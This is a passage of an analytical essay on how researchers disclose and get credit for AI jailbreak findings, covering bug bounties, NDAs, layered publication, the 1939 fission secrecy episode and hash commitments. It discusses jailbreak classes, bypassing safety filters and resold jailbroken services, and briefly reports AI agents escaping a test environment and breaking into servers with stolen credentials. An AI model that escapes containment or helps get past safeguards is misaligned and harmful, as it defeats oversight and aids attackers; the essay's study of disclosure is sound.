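A fix for a jailbreak is less complete than a software patch, however. Google has argued that such problems need "long-term, cross-disciplinary efforts". Barton-Cooper and Gleave disagree, because some methods let a developer block a whole class of jailbreaks from a few examples. But they also cite research by one of them that found tens to hundreds of universal jailbreaks in two of four leading models by combining simple techniques that were already public. Blocking one of those leaves the others. The hosted model therefore seems to fall between software and locks, because its repairs spread instantly but cover only part of the problem.

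The software analogy mostly fails once people have downloaded a model's weights, the numbers produced by training that are needed to run it. The developer can offer a safer version, but it can't change the copies people already have or see what they do with them. Davies reports that such open-weight models are 15 times easier to break than closed ones. Publishing a recipe for breaking one would lead to almost no repairs. Keeping the recipe secret doesn't help much either, because without a fix it only delays attackers until they find the recipe themselves, which may be very soon. The finding worth publishing is how much a downloaded model helps with serious harm once somebody has broken it, because developers and governments can use that when they decide whether to release the next model's weights.

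### What attackers already know

The case for openness rests partly on the claim that attackers already know about jailbreaks. There is recent evidence that some do. HSToday's *ISIS-Backed Terror Group Using Major AI Tools to Plan Attacks* describes a study in which Antonia Juelich, a security researcher at Cambridge, conducted 57 interviews with 27 former members of the Nigerian jihadist group Boko Haram. They told her that foreign operatives had visited one faction's camps between 2023 and 2025 to train commanders to use AI and get around its safeguards. One session reportedly drew 30 to 50 people. The former members said AI had led to more powerful explosives and better-coordinated attacks. Juelich did not measure how much AI had helped, or test whether the same methods would work on the latest safeguards.

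Criminals also sell the results of jailbreaking, so their customers don't need to learn how to do it. *Russian Hacker Turns Jailbroken Claude Into Pentest Platform* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that a Russian-speaking hacker built a commercial attack tool on jailbroken Claude models. A month later, *Uncensored AI Service Tied to Grok, Despite Its No-Jailbreak Claims* (Todd) described a website that resells jailbroken access to Grok. The site appears in Google search results and publicly lists five pricing tiers. *Uncensored AI sold on hacking forum as alternative to ChatGPT and Claude* (Markovic, 2026) covers another subscription service, which can generate malware.

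The best-resourced groups do their own research, so they have little need of a student's paper. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes an operation, disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026, by a rival AI laboratory that wanted to copy Claude's private reasoning. The laboratory sent more than 12,000 requests, each using a different technique, and built a larger campaign on the techniques that worked.

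If attackers know about a flaw and the public doesn't, secrecy mainly keeps users and governments from protecting themselves. It can also protect a negligent company. In October 2025, Barton-Cooper sent Grok's developer a universal jailbreak, with redacted evidence that the model had given step-by-step guidance on a chemical weapon. According to Barton-Cooper and Gleave, he received only an automated reply.

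The same evidence also supports restraint. Boko Haram's commanders learned from outside trainers, and lower-ranking fighters generally had to pass their questions up to somebody with access. The commanders were in the Goldilocks zone, since they could use a method but seem to have relied on others to supply it. Some attackers also seem to read what researchers disclose. While planning attacks on particular companies, one of the extortion groups in Anthropic's report seems to have collected submissions to bug bounties, which pay outsiders to report flaws.

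AI is probably extending the Goldilocks zone to less skilled people. Anthropic says that operations which needed many skilled people a year earlier are now within reach of individuals. When it analysed 832 accounts it had banned for cyber misuse between March 2025 and March 2026, it concluded that technical skill no longer separated the most dangerous users from the rest. A paper that once helped only experts may now help anyone whose AI model can read it. AI could also shrink the zone from the top, if it makes it easier for attackers to find jailbreaks without help from published papers.

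Safeguards slow some people down, even though nobody has made them unbreakable. Davies reports that testers took five hours to get past the safeguards against biological misuse, but only ten minutes to get past those for other harmful content. Anthropic describes a researcher who planned to give a bird flu virus mutations that could help it spread among mammals. The researcher used only the company's weaker models, because filters on the stronger ones block that kind of work, and Anthropic judges that the help was mostly clerical. A published method for getting past those filters could have let the researcher use the stronger models.

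It is hard to tell how much published research contributed to any of these cases. The claim that attackers already know what researchers publish is convincing for the general fact that models can be broken, and for old techniques that still work. It is much weaker for a new universal jailbreak of the most capable model on the market.

### Publishing a finding in layers

A researcher can publish some parts of a finding and withhold others. A finding like the student's has four layers: the flaw's existence, its class, its severity, and the working recipe for exploiting it. Suppose her jailbreak works on three of the four hosted models she tested and on the only downloadable one. The table shows what each layer might contain.

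| Layer | What the student could write | Who needs it before a fix |
|---|---|---|
| Existence | Four widely used models have a universal jailbreak. | Users, governments, all developers |
| Class | The fault is in how the models learned to refuse, not in the filters around them. | Developers, researchers working on defences |
| Severity | The models answered 80 of 100 forbidden test requests, and experts judged 30 answers seriously useful. | Developers, policymakers |
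| Recipe | The exact inputs and the order in which to use them. | The affected developers and a few trusted checkers |

Revealing that a jailbreak exists is mostly an attention hazard, because it may encourage people to search for it. The hazard is mild, since Davies reports that testers have broken every leading model they tried. Revealing the class of jailbreak is closer to an idea hazard. It lets other developers check their own models, but it might also be all a skilled attacker needs.

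Policymakers particularly need the severity layer, as the Fable 5 order showed. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the government gave it only verbal evidence of a narrow jailbreak. It said the method amounted to asking the model to read some code and fix the flaws in it, and that other public models could find the same flaws. Anthropic had an obvious interest in playing the matter down, but Willison (2026) quotes a similar account from Katie Moussouris, who set up Microsoft's first bug bounty. If Anthropic and Moussouris are right, officials treated a minor jailbreak as a major one, and a widely used model went offline.

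Anthropic has since begun work with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others on a common scale for jailbreak severity. Quartz (2026) lists its four measures: how much capability the jailbreak adds, across how many areas, how easily someone could turn it into a weapon, and how easily others could discover it. A minister or another scientist could learn a good deal from such ratings without learning the method. The student should keep the models' actual answers out of the severity layer, because thirty useful answers about weapons would still be a data hazard even after every company had blocked her jailbreak.

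The recipe has the fewest legitimate readers, but without it other scientists can't repeat her experiment. Once the three companies have fixed their hosted models, it would be safer for her to say more about how the jailbreak works, but the jailbreak would still work on every downloaded copy of the fourth model. Barton-Cooper and Gleave would let researchers describe their work at a high level after a fix or a set period, but would keep the full prompts and harmful outputs confidential.

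Anthropic followed a similar pattern in its misuse report. In a case about fraudulent dating apps, it published the web addresses and app names that defenders could look for, and outlined how the apps had evaded store reviews. It gave more specific identifying details, such as the publisher identities behind the store listings, directly to Apple and Google.

Readers may be able to work out a withheld layer from the published ones. Partnership on AI, a non-profit that brings together companies, academics and campaigners, describes a hypothetical case in which an organisation publishes only the parts of a project it believes are safe, and a student then reconstructs the rest. The student with the jailbreak could ask a skilled colleague to try to rebuild the recipe from the first three layers before she releases them.

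Partnership on AI spent several years trying to turn such ideas into common practice. Its *Managing the Risks of AI Research* (2021) made six recommendations. Researchers should report more about their work and discuss its consequences openly; research leaders should review risks earlier and praise people who identify them; and conferences should consider consequences in peer review and set up a separate review for risky papers. NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, had begun requiring a statement of broader impacts in 2020, and it added a checklist that covered societal impact the next year. Partnership on AI still labels its guide to staged and limited release a work in progress. One problem it hoped to solve was that researchers who held back a discovery for fear of misuse could lose credit for it, because they had "no way to register their research insight without publishing the work in full".

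## How do researchers get credit for such findings today?

Most finders still face the choice that Partnership on AI complained about. In 2026 a researcher who has found a dangerous jailbreak can write a paper about it, post it on social media, enter it in a company's bug bounty or tell the company privately. To compare these routes, suppose the student's jailbreak works on hosted models from three companies and gets them to help with biological weapons.

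### Another jailbreak paper

The quickest academic route is a preprint, which gives the student a public date and a paper that others can cite. Unless she has warned the companies, they learn of the jailbreak at the same time as attackers. Acceptance at a conference adds the referees' approval, but review takes months. AI researchers commonly post the preprint while they wait, so the method has often been public for some time when the referees decide.

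Some critics doubt that academic credit goes to the right work. In *Do Not Write That Jailbreak Paper* (2024), the AI security researcher Javier Rando compares jailbreaking to ImageNet, an image-recognition contest in which teams spent years trying to raise their scores on a single test. He complains that many papers offer another way to break models already known to be breakable, and add little to the understanding of why safeguards fail. He wants researchers to look for new kinds of weakness instead.

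The incentives help explain why such papers keep coming. A student who varies a known attack may have a result within weeks and can summarise it in one number, the attack success rate (the share of forbidden requests the model answers). A defence takes longer to test because it has to withstand attacks nobody has thought of yet, and somebody may break it soon after publication. In Heesen's terms, the jailbreak paper probably earns more credit per hour of work.

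The number can also mislead. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2025) argue in *Comparison requires valid measurement* that researchers often compare success rates that are not comparable, either because the rates measure different things or because they measure them badly. One common difference is the number of attempts. If an attack works with probability p on each try, and the tries are independent, the chance that at least one of k tries succeeds is

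1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

An attack that works on 2 per cent of tries has about a 64 per cent chance of succeeding at least once in 50 tries. Comparing that figure with a rival attack's 30 per cent success rate on a single try makes the first attack look twice as good, although it is far weaker.

Researchers also have to decide which answers count as harmful, and they usually use another AI model as the judge. Suppose an attack succeeds on 10 per cent of requests. If the judge correctly identifies 90 per cent of the successes but wrongly counts 20 per cent of the failures as successes, the paper will report a success rate of 27 per cent, and two thirds of the reported successes will be mistakes. The choice of requests also affects the rate, since a model may readily insult someone but refuse to help with a weapon. A team can therefore report a record success rate without having a better attack, while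 still giving attackers another method to try.

There is a good case for attack research, though. People who design a safeguard are poor judges of whether it works, because they tend to test it against the attacks they had in mind. In *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018) examined nine defences against inputs that fool AI models. All nine had passed peer review at the same leading conference, but six broke completely and a seventh broke in part. Without the attack paper, other researchers might have kept building on defences that didn't work.

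Attacks also help developers build defenses. Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) describes how the company has an AI model generate many variations on a known jailbreak, then trains a filter to block them all. The filter works best on attacks like the original and less well on unfamiliar ones. This is a good reason to look for attacks, but it also supports Rando, because a company that can generate variations itself gains much more from a new kind of attack than from one more variation in a paper.

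Neither defence requires the student to publish her recipe. Athalye and his colleagues attacked research prototypes, but her jailbreak works on products that many people use. The companies can also train their filters on a private report. If she left the recipe out, however, her paper would lack the evidence that referees normally expect.

### A post on social media

A social media post takes less work than a paper and may reach more people within an hour. Barton-Cooper and Gleave say that many jailbreakers publish on X rather than accept the secrecy rules of a bounty program. AI companies then learn of the jailbreak no earlier than attackers do, although they may notice it quickly. Anthropic works with firms that watch public forums and black markets for jailbreaks, and invites people to report universal jailbreaks they have seen on social media (Anthropic, 2025).

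Someone who posts a finding online gets a date and an audience, but no certification. After the release of Claude Fable 5, a well-known jailbreaker called Pliny posted what he said was a way past its safeguards. Anthropic replied that it had found no evidence of anyone getting truly dangerous content past its strongest safeguards, according to VPNCentral's *Anthropic Disputes Claude Fable 5 Jailbreak Claims After Pliny Posts Alleged Bypass*. The disagreement was partly about what counts as a jailbreak. Getting a model to answer a question it would normally refuse is easier than defeating the separate filter that checks for the most dangerous material, and somebody who saw only the post and the denial could not tell how much Pliny had achieved.

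The student also takes a legal risk whichever route she chooses. Companies' usage policies forbid people from seeking harmful answers, so she has probably broken the rules just by testing her jailbreak. Through their reporting programmes, many companies promise not to take legal action against people who report security flaws in good faith, but Barton-Cooper and Gleave warn that this promise may not cover jailbreaks, because the programmes often exclude them.

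### What the bounties pay for

OpenAI (2026) launched a public bounty for safety problems in March but excluded jailbreaks. It handles some of the most serious jailbreaks in private campaigns instead. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 Bio Bounty Program* (2026), which opened for applications in April, offered $25,000 to the first person to find a single prompt that would get the model to answer all five biology test questions from a fresh chat without triggering its moderation system. In July OpenAI (2026) turned the campaign into a continuing programme, extended it to GPT-5.6 and later models, and doubled the reward.

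Anthropic ran a similar bounty in May 2025 through HackerOne, a company that manages such programmes for others. Anthropic offered up to $25,000 for a universal jailbreak that could get past unreleased filters and get help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. When it released Claude Opus 4 later that month, it moved the participants to a new programme with no announced end date.

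The table compares these bounties with a channel that Anthropic opened in the summer of 2026 for cyber jailbreaks, which get a model to help with hacking.

| | OpenAI: biological misuse | Anthropic: weapons misuse | Anthropic: cyber jailbreaks in Fable 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Who may take part** | Applicants whom OpenAI accepts | Applicants whom Anthropic invites | Anyone |
| **Reward** | $50,000 for a universal jailbreak, less for partial success | Up to $25,000 in the May 2025 round | No payment |
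| **NDA** | Yes | Yes | No |
| **May the finder publish?** | Only with OpenAI's consent | Only with Anthropic's consent, even after a fix | Yes, after agreeing the timing with Anthropic |
| **May she warn other companies?** | Unclear | Unclear | Yes |
| **Who grades the finding** | OpenAI, by unpublished criteria | Anthropic, by unpublished criteria | Anthropic, which has published a draft severity scale |

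OpenAI's April terms in effect paid for priority. The first complete success earned the full reward, and OpenAI promised nothing to anyone who came second. The July announcement omits the word "first", so a later finder may now have a better chance of being paid.

A student who won a prize from OpenAI for a jailbreak would gain money and the company's respect, but very little that a university could recognise. OpenAI's NDA covers "all prompts, completions, findings, and communications", so she could not put the jailbreak in her thesis without permission. OpenAI would have a dated record of her discovery, much as the Royal Society did for its fellows. But if another team published the same method a month later, she would need OpenAI's consent to use that record, or her own messages, to prove that she had it first.

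Barton-Cooper and Gleave also find it unclear whether either NDA would let her warn the other two companies. These contracts therefore work worst for the jailbreaks that affect the most products.

Anthropic says it limits participation in its programme so that it can give timely feedback, and that payment encourages people to report jailbreaks they might otherwise sell, share or keep to themselves. It also withholds details of the weapons scenarios it worries about most, to avoid making misuse more likely. The same concern would justify keeping the test questions secret, since a list of the questions that matter most for a biological weapon would help an attacker.

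These reasons explain a temporary embargo better than a permanent one. Anthropic aims to strengthen its filters against a newly discovered jailbreak within days or weeks, depending on the threat. After that, the exact prompts may still need to stay secret, but a one-sentence statement that the student found a universal jailbreak in a certain month, and that Anthropic confirmed it, seems less likely to cause harm and would give her a good part of the credit she needs.

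Barton-Cooper and Gleave think the present NDAs protect the companies' reputations more than they protect the public. They would let finders tell governments and other affected companies about their findings, and give a general account of their work after an embargo. They also quote Katie Moussouris, who asks why anybody would sign an NDA to tell an organisation what is wrong with it, especially when it may not pay them. Readers of the technology forum Hacker News raised similar objections to OpenAI's bounty. One said the subject was well within their interests, but that "signing an NDA in this area is a lot to ask."

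Some of those readers also objected that a participant has no recourse if the company rejects her submission. The company has an interest in marking findings down, since it may have to pay for a successful one and will probably want to advertise how well its safeguards held up. Barton-Cooper and Gleave do not show that this has biased any particular bounty decision, and outsiders would find it hard to check because they can't see the submissions or the criteria. Barton-Cooper and Gleave want companies to publish their criteria and let an independent expert hear appeals. A company could publish its criteria without revealing its test questions, for instance by saying how many of them an attack must get the model to answer, and how completely.

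### An open channel, but only for hacking

Anthropic's channel for cyber jailbreaks allows a researcher to do much of what the weapons bounties do not. She can take public credit if she agrees on the timing with Anthropic, and she can warn every company whose model has the same weakness. She gives up the chance of payment, which may suit an academic better than someone who finds flaws for a living.

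Barton-Cooper and Gleave attribute the difference to outside pressure rather than to the severity of the risk. Quartz reported the plan for the channel in July, as the US government lifted the restrictions that had taken Fable 5 offline, and Anthropic then had good reason to show that it could deal with such reports. That pressure may explain why Anthropic acted when it did, but the customs of computer security may explain why it chose these terms. Anthropic points out that security researchers have long believed that defenders gain more than attackers when people find software flaws and disclose them responsibly. Biologists have no comparable tradition of publishing ways to make weapons.

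Anthropic already offered similar terms to people who found ordinary software flaws in its products. Under the May 2026 rules of its security bounty, Anthropic promises to acknowledge a report within three business days, to name the finder in any public disclosure if the finder agrees, and not to sue researchers who follow the rules in good faith. It also supports researchers' right to publish after they coordinate with the company. As in OpenAI's April terms, only the first person to report a flaw gets paid. The rules exclude jailbreaks and refer people who find them to an email address.

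The draft severity scale that Anthropic published with the cyber channel could become a new source of credit, since a finder could put an official rating on her CV. But a careful researcher would get a lower rating than a careless one for the same discovery, because the rating depends partly on how easily others could discover the jailbreak. A method that is already public gets full marks on that measure, and one that a trusted person has kept confidential gets none.

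Waiting could lower her rating further, because the scale measures what a jailbreak adds to the tools attackers already have. Anthropic gives the example of Log4Shell, a flaw in widely used software that became public in December 2021. A jailbreak that got a model to discover the flaw at that time would have been serious, but it would rate zero today because every security scanner already detects Log4Shell.

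Both rules suit a company deciding what to repair first, because it needs to know how much danger a jailbreak poses now, but they would be poor rules for deciding how much recognition the finder deserves. A rating meant for her CV should record how serious the jailbreak was when she reported it, and ignore whether she kept it secret.

### Telling the company privately

A researcher who can't get into a bounty, or won't sign an NDA, can still write to the company. According to Barton-Cooper and Gleave, OpenAI and Anthropic are the only leading developers with a concrete way to report jailbreaks, and somebody outside their bounties has nowhere safe to report one that helps with weapons. This seems too strong for Anthropic, whose *Public Vulnerability Reporting* offers a form on which anybody can submit a universal jailbreak that draws out information about biological threats. Anthropic also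 lists an email address for jailbreaks in general. On the page with the form, Anthropic thanks people for reporting but doesn't promise a reply, payment or public credit.

Other companies offer less. Google DeepMind, Meta and SpaceXAI, the developer of Grok, leave jailbreaks out of their programmes for reporting flaws. Barton-Cooper and Gleave tried the reporting options in Google's product. They could give an answer a thumbs-down and label it unsafe, or fill in a form explaining why the content was illegal in their country. Neither option had room to describe how a jailbreak works, and Google warned on the legal form that it might take no action. Barton-Cooper received only an automated reply from the address that SpaceXAI recommends for such problems.

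Companies may have a legal motive for staying silent. Barton-Cooper and Gleave cite legal scholars who warned in 2024 that a developer might avoid documenting its models' risks because the record could later help prove negligence. Nobody has shown that this is why SpaceXAI did not answer, and an understaffed safety team would also explain the silence.

Personal contacts work better than public addresses for reporting findings to companies. Barton-Cooper and Gleave have had to approach people they knew on the relevant teams to get attention for theirs. Even Gleave's organisation, FAR.AI, finds that companies listen but dispute how serious a jailbreak is and decide for themselves when to fix it. A student without such contacts is at a disadvantage before anyone looks at her work.

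If the company does respond, it can start fixing the flaw before attackers learn the method, but the student gains little. She has a copy of a dated message, but a rival may doubt that the attachment contained the jailbreak she now describes, and no independent reviewer has judged her finding. Barton-Cooper and Gleave propose that an independent clearinghouse take such reports and credit the finders afterwards.

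### Research that stays inside the company

Company researchers have a salary and a safe place to report what they find, so they depend less on publication than the student does. But they still need a reputation if they want to change jobs, and their employer decides what they may publish. The *Financial Times* reported in April 2025 that Google DeepMind had introduced a six-month embargo on generative AI papers it considered strategic, and that researchers had to persuade several colleagues before publishing. Former staff said the company had become especially wary of papers that might help competitors or make its Gemini models look worse than rivals.

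Under a strict priority rule, a six-month embargo reduces a researcher's expected credit by 22 per cent if rivals would take two years on average to reach the same result, and by 63 per cent if they would take six months, according to the earlier formula for credit lost by waiting. The researcher bears this loss, although the company chose the delay. The company can compensate her with pay or promotion, but another employer may never learn about her work.

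Calvin French-Owen, an engineer who had recently left OpenAI, wrote in *Reflections on OpenAI* (2025) that much of the company's safety work remained unpublished. Writing a paper takes weeks that a team could spend on its next project, and some results are too minor to justify the time. Others are hazardous to publish. For example, a company that has found a universal jailbreak for its own model should not publish the method. But a company that wanted to hide an embarrassing result could also claim it was hazardous, and outsiders could not tell whether that was true.

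Strauss, Moure and colleagues (2025), in *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research*, argue that companies have a commercial motive to avoid publicising, or even doing, research that could hurt sales or attract regulation. They collected 1,178 papers on AI safety and reliability, published between January 2020 and March 2025 by five large AI companies and six American universities. Only 4 per cent of the companies' papers dealt with high-risk areas of everyday use, such as medicine, finance, persuasion and misinformation. This is weak evidence that companies withhold findings, because the share was only 6 per cent at the universities, which had no product to protect. We also can't tell from published papers how many went unpublished.

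Strauss and colleagues show how much credit company researchers can earn when their employers let them publish. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each had far more citations for their safety work than any of the six universities. A safety researcher who wants to be widely read therefore has good reason to join a company and accept its control over what she publishes.

Sometimes the company takes the credit itself. The title page of *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* lists Anthropic and no individual authors. According to the report, the bounty and other tests turned up a few potentially effective jailbreaks, which Anthropic found ways to block. Withholding the methods was sensible, but readers cannot tell who found the jailbreaks, and an employee who helped could point only to a report under her employer's name. If a company listed one of its AI models as the author, she would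 have even less evidence of her contribution.

### The dismissals at OpenAI

Company staff sometimes share unpublished findings with outside evaluators, who can certify them independently. This is much less risky than publishing a paper, but it depends on employees knowing what they may say. A dispute at OpenAI in October 2026 was partly about this.

In July, AI agents that OpenAI was testing escaped from their test environment and used stolen credentials to break into servers at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. OpenAI brought in METR, an independent non-profit that evaluates AI systems, to investigate, and METR published a detailed report in late August. In early October, OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni.

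CBS News' *OpenAI defends firing AI safety researchers over alleged "breach of trust"* (2026) reports OpenAI's statement that an investigation found the three researchers had "violated clear policies on handling sensitive information". The company denied that the dismissals were related to safety concerns or speaking out, and said its work required a high degree of trust. ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026) notes that the company gave no further details.

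Korbak said OpenAI told him he was dismissed because of how he had communicated with METR. He replied that talking to METR was his job, and said he had received no further details. Balesni had been working with other companies on ways to keep AI systems open to monitoring. According to a letter from the three researchers, he had taken care to remove sensitive details from material before sharing it. He believes OpenAI dismissed them for putting safety ahead of its short-term interests. In the letter, the researchers also said that the way OpenAI had talked about the dismissals might discourage other staff from disagreeing openly about safety.

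The public evidence does not settle who was right. A company that gives an evaluator access to its systems can reasonably limit what employees pass on, and an employee who removes the details he considers sensitive may leave in others that the company wanted to protect. But OpenAI has not said publicly what information the three mishandled. Even if it had good grounds to dismiss them, colleagues who don't know what they were forbidden to share have reason to tell the next evaluator less.

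## Can a finding's date be fixed without publishing it?

A researcher who withholds a finding today usually depends on someone else to confirm when she made it. Physicists faced this problem in 1939, when a few of them realised that the results they were about to publish might help Germany build an atomic bomb. They proposed that journals receive and date papers without printing them, but a team in Paris rejected the proposal.

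### The fission papers of 1939

In January 1939 physicists learned that a uranium nucleus can split when a neutron hits it, a process they named fission. If each split released more than one new neutron, those neutrons could split other nuclei in a chain reaction that might power a reactor or a bomb. Leo Szilard, a Hungarian refugee in New York, had worried about chain reactions since 1933. On 2 February he wrote to Frédéric Joliot, who led the Paris team with Hans von Halban and Lew Kowarski. Szilard warned of bombs that would be dangerous "particularly in the hands of certain governments", and promised a cable if physicists in America agreed to stop publishing on the subject.

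Weart (1976), in *Scientists with a secret*, reconstructed what happened next from letters and interviews. Enrico Fermi, the leading nuclear physicist at Columbia University, wrote to Joliot two days after Szilard did. He mentioned that he was working on fission but said nothing about secrecy. No cable came, and the French had every reason to think that Fermi would publish, so in March they reported in *Nature* that fission does release neutrons.

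Fermi and Szilard had found the same thing in separate experiments. They had already sent their papers to the *Physical Review* and asked the editor to hold them. Once the French note appeared, Fermi thought there was no secret left to keep. Szilard disagreed, because nobody had yet published the number of neutrons per fission, which determines whether a chain reaction can keep going. In his reminiscences, printed in *The Intellectual Migration*, he says he expected Joliot to "come around" if the Americans held out, since they could read Joliot's results while withholding their own.

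On 31 March Szilard's friend Victor Weisskopf cabled the plan to Halban, suggesting that "papers be sent to periodicals as usual but printing be delayed" until it was certain that no harm would follow. Meanwhile, laboratories in America, England, France and Denmark would exchange manuscripts. Weart explains that the journals' role was to certify priority. The editor of the *Physical Review* was cooperating, a group in Washington had promised to withhold its future papers, and two leading British physicists backed the plan.

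Joliot refused in early April. On 7 April his team sent *Nature* an estimate of three to four neutrons per fission. The journal printed it on 22 April, and the Columbia group published too. According to Weart, the French estimate convinced many physicists that a chain reaction was a real possibility. Scientists in Britain and Germany alerted their governments, and official research programmes followed.

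Joliot explained himself to Szilard in a letter of 19 April. He wrote that people whom Szilard had not warned were also working on the question, and that journals and newspapers had already explained how much energy fission might release. He called these his only reasons and did not mention priority. He said he would support an agreement if it covered every laboratory able to do the work. Weart, relying partly on what the team remembered later, gives a longer list of reasons. The French feared that rivals who published would eclipse them, and that they would then struggle to raise money for research on nuclear power. They also disliked secrecy on principle, doubted that private manuscripts would stay out of Germany, and thought a bomb was many years away.

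Joliot was unlikely to admit to ambition in a letter to a man whose request he had just refused. He also knew what it was like to come second, since he and his wife, Irène Curie, had narrowly missed discovering both the neutron and the positron, as Weart recounts in the Nuclear Museum's *Spencer Weart’s Interview*. In the fission race, Kowarski says in the Nuclear Museum's *Lew Kowarski’s Interview*, one of the two Paris experiments gave its result eight days before Fermi's and the other eight days after.

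Priority was probably one of several motives, and the plan partly served it. Dated papers held at *Nature* and the *Physical Review* would have shown who had counted the neutrons first. But they could not have stopped another laboratory from publishing, and an unprinted paper would have done little to impress potential funders of a French reactor.

### Papers held until after the war

A similar plan succeeded in America the next year, when the war had weakened most of the objections. In June 1940, as German troops overran France, the physicist Gregory Breit wrote to journal editors and asked them to send papers on fission to a committee he chaired, which would show sensitive papers only to a limited number of researchers. Breit expected to publish them eventually, with their original dates and an acknowledgement of the authors' public spirit. Weart says that within a few weeks the physicists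 had imposed total censorship on American fission research, without government participation.

Szilard doubted that a date would be enough for everyone. He told the official uranium committee that physicists who had not yet made a name for themselves should be compensated for giving up publication, and suggested a special fund to supplement their salaries.

The most famous of the delayed papers announced the discovery of plutonium. The *Physical Review* published *Radioactive Element 94 from deuterons on uranium* (Seaborg, McMillan and colleagues, 1946) in April 1946, with a note giving the date of receipt as 28 January 1941 and saying the letter "was voluntarily withheld from publication until the end of the war". According to APS News' *How the Discovery Papers on Plutonium Were Finally Published* (2024), it was one of 18 withheld letters and articles that the editor sent for printing together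 after consulting the authors. Glenn Seaborg and Edwin McMillan shared the 1951 Nobel Prize in Chemistry for the work.

A delay of more than five years evidently did them little harm, but they had advantages that the student with the jailbreak lacks. Wartime secrecy also restrained their most likely rivals. And an official American report discussed plutonium within days of the bombing of Hiroshima and Nagasaki, so physicists knew how much the discovery mattered before they could read the original research.

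Halban and Kowarski escaped to England in 1940, continued their research at Cambridge, and this time kept their results out of print. The Royal Society's *Letter and memorandum from J D Griffith Davies*, dated 5 December 1940, acknowledges a paper of theirs on the uranium nucleus. The Society's assistant secretary recorded the paper in the register and put it in the safe. James Chadwick, who had discovered the neutron, asked the Society to look after another of their papers because it would be "inadvisable" to publish it. The Society's catalogue entry *Papers concerning nuclear fission by Hans von Halban and Lew Kowarski* names two other depositors and states that the papers were intended for eventual publication in the Society's *Proceedings*.

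Mills, who catalogued the deposit, counts twelve papers, covering the components of a nuclear reactor and how to make plutonium from uranium. The Society agreed to keep them sealed "until conditions allow" publication. By 1946 conditions had eased enough for the American plutonium papers to appear, but the Society's envelopes stayed shut until 31 May 2007, when the physicist Brian Cox broke the wax seals for an anniversary of Chadwick's discovery. By then both authors were dead. The History News Network's *70 year-old nuclear reactor instructions revealed* quotes the Society's head of library and archives as saying that the papers had only recently come to light, so apparently nobody had been responsible for deciding when to open them.

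The deposit gave Halban and Kowarski excellent evidence of what they knew and when, but hardly any credit while they were alive. Their reputation rests largely on work they published. Nesvizhevsky and Villain (2017), for instance, credit them and Joliot with demonstrating that a chain reaction was possible, which the team had argued in print in 1939. Historians could not use the sealed papers either. Weart's 1976 account says the French were committed to heavy water as the material for slowing neutrons in a reactor, while Mills says they thought graphite would work as well. The evidence on this point was still sealed when Weart published.

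### Publishing a code in place of the paper

The student can fix her finding's date without depositing it in a learned society's safe. She can use a hash commitment, publishing a short code that commits her to a text she keeps secret. The code comes from a hash function, a public procedure that turns a text of any length into a code of fixed length. The same text always produces the same code, but changing a single comma produces a completely different one.

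Call the hash function H and the text of her finding m. She then takes these steps:

1. She writes m in full, including her name, the models she tested, her results and the method.
2. Her computer generates a long random value, r.
3. She computes c = H(r‖m), where the symbol ‖ means that m follows directly after r.
4. She publishes c, and keeps exact copies of r and m to herself.
5. When it is safe, she publishes r and m. Anyone can compute H(r‖m) again and check that the answer is c.

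Cryptographers want a commitment to be *hiding*, which means that nobody can learn anything useful about m from c. They also want it to be *binding*, which means that the student cannot later produce a different text that fits the same c.

The random value r keeps others from guessing the finding. Without it, the student would publish only H(m). If m was a single sentence naming the type of weakness she had found, a rival could write a million plausible sentences, hash them all in seconds, and see whether any of the codes matched hers. An attacker could do the same with possible jailbreaks, without sending the model any requests that the company might notice. If r is 256 bits long, each sentence has about 10⁷⁷ possible codes, which is far too many to try.

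How binding a hash is depends on how hard it is to find two inputs with the same code. With a 512-bit hash, a cheat using the best general method would have to try about 2²⁵⁶ inputs, which is far beyond any computer. Galileo's anagram for Venus was much less binding because its letters made two sensible sentences.

The student also has to fix the length of r in advance. Otherwise she could move the boundary between r and m without changing the hash. If r is "4k9" and m is "unsafe", she could later claim that r was "4k9un" and m was "safe".

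With a hash commitment, the student has to preserve the text and r herself, because the public has only the code, whereas the Royal Society kept the papers in its envelopes. If she loses r, or saves her text with one altered character, she can never open her commitment. She should leave a copy of both with somebody she trusts. For a very long embargo, she should also renew the commitment from time to time with a newer hash function, since researchers have already broken older ones such as MD5 and SHA-1.

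She can also commit to the recipe separately. She first computes a code for the recipe alone, using a separate random value, and puts that code in m in place of the recipe. When she opens m, readers see that the jailbreak existed, what kind it was and how severe, but they see only the code for the recipe. She can open that code later, or open it only to a referee who promises to keep the recipe secret.

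### Anthropic's ledger

Anthropic has used this technique on a large scale since May 2026. The company uses its Claude models to look for flaws in open-source software and reports them privately to the people who maintain each program. It also publishes a ledger of commitments to these findings, made with the hash function SHA-3-512. According to Anthropic (2026), the ledger held 7,349 entries on 2 November. By then the company had reported 5,087 flaws in 680 projects and knew of fixes for 629.

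Each entry reveals more as the finding moves towards publication.

| Stage | What the public can see |
|---|---|
| **Before Anthropic tells the maintainer** | The hash and a commitment date |
| **After it sends the report** | Also the status, the severity ratings and the date of discovery |
| **After the disclosure period ends** | Also the project, the type of flaw and an identifier, which normally links to the text behind the hash |
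| **If Anthropic withdraws the entry before revealing it** | Only the hash and commitment date, with a mark to show the withdrawal |

Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026) explains how to check an entry. The hidden text is a structured file with fields in a fixed order, including the project, the location of the flaw, a description and the steps to reproduce it. A reader downloads the file, hashes it and compares the result with the ledger. The file includes a hash of the program that demonstrates the flaw, but not the program itself, so Anthropic can reveal the file without releasing a working attack.

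The list of fields does not include a random value. This probably matters little for a long technical report, because a rival would have to guess every word of the description. A short report would be much easier to guess, so the student should not copy this part of the design.

The dates are a bigger problem, because Anthropic says the commitment date comes from its own records and "can be earlier than the date the hash was computed or first listed here". A sceptic therefore has no reason to rely on that date in a dispute over who was first. The useful date is the day somebody outside the company first saw the hash. Anthropic publishes a checksum with every dated version of the page, which makes that day easier to establish, but only if outsiders keep copies.

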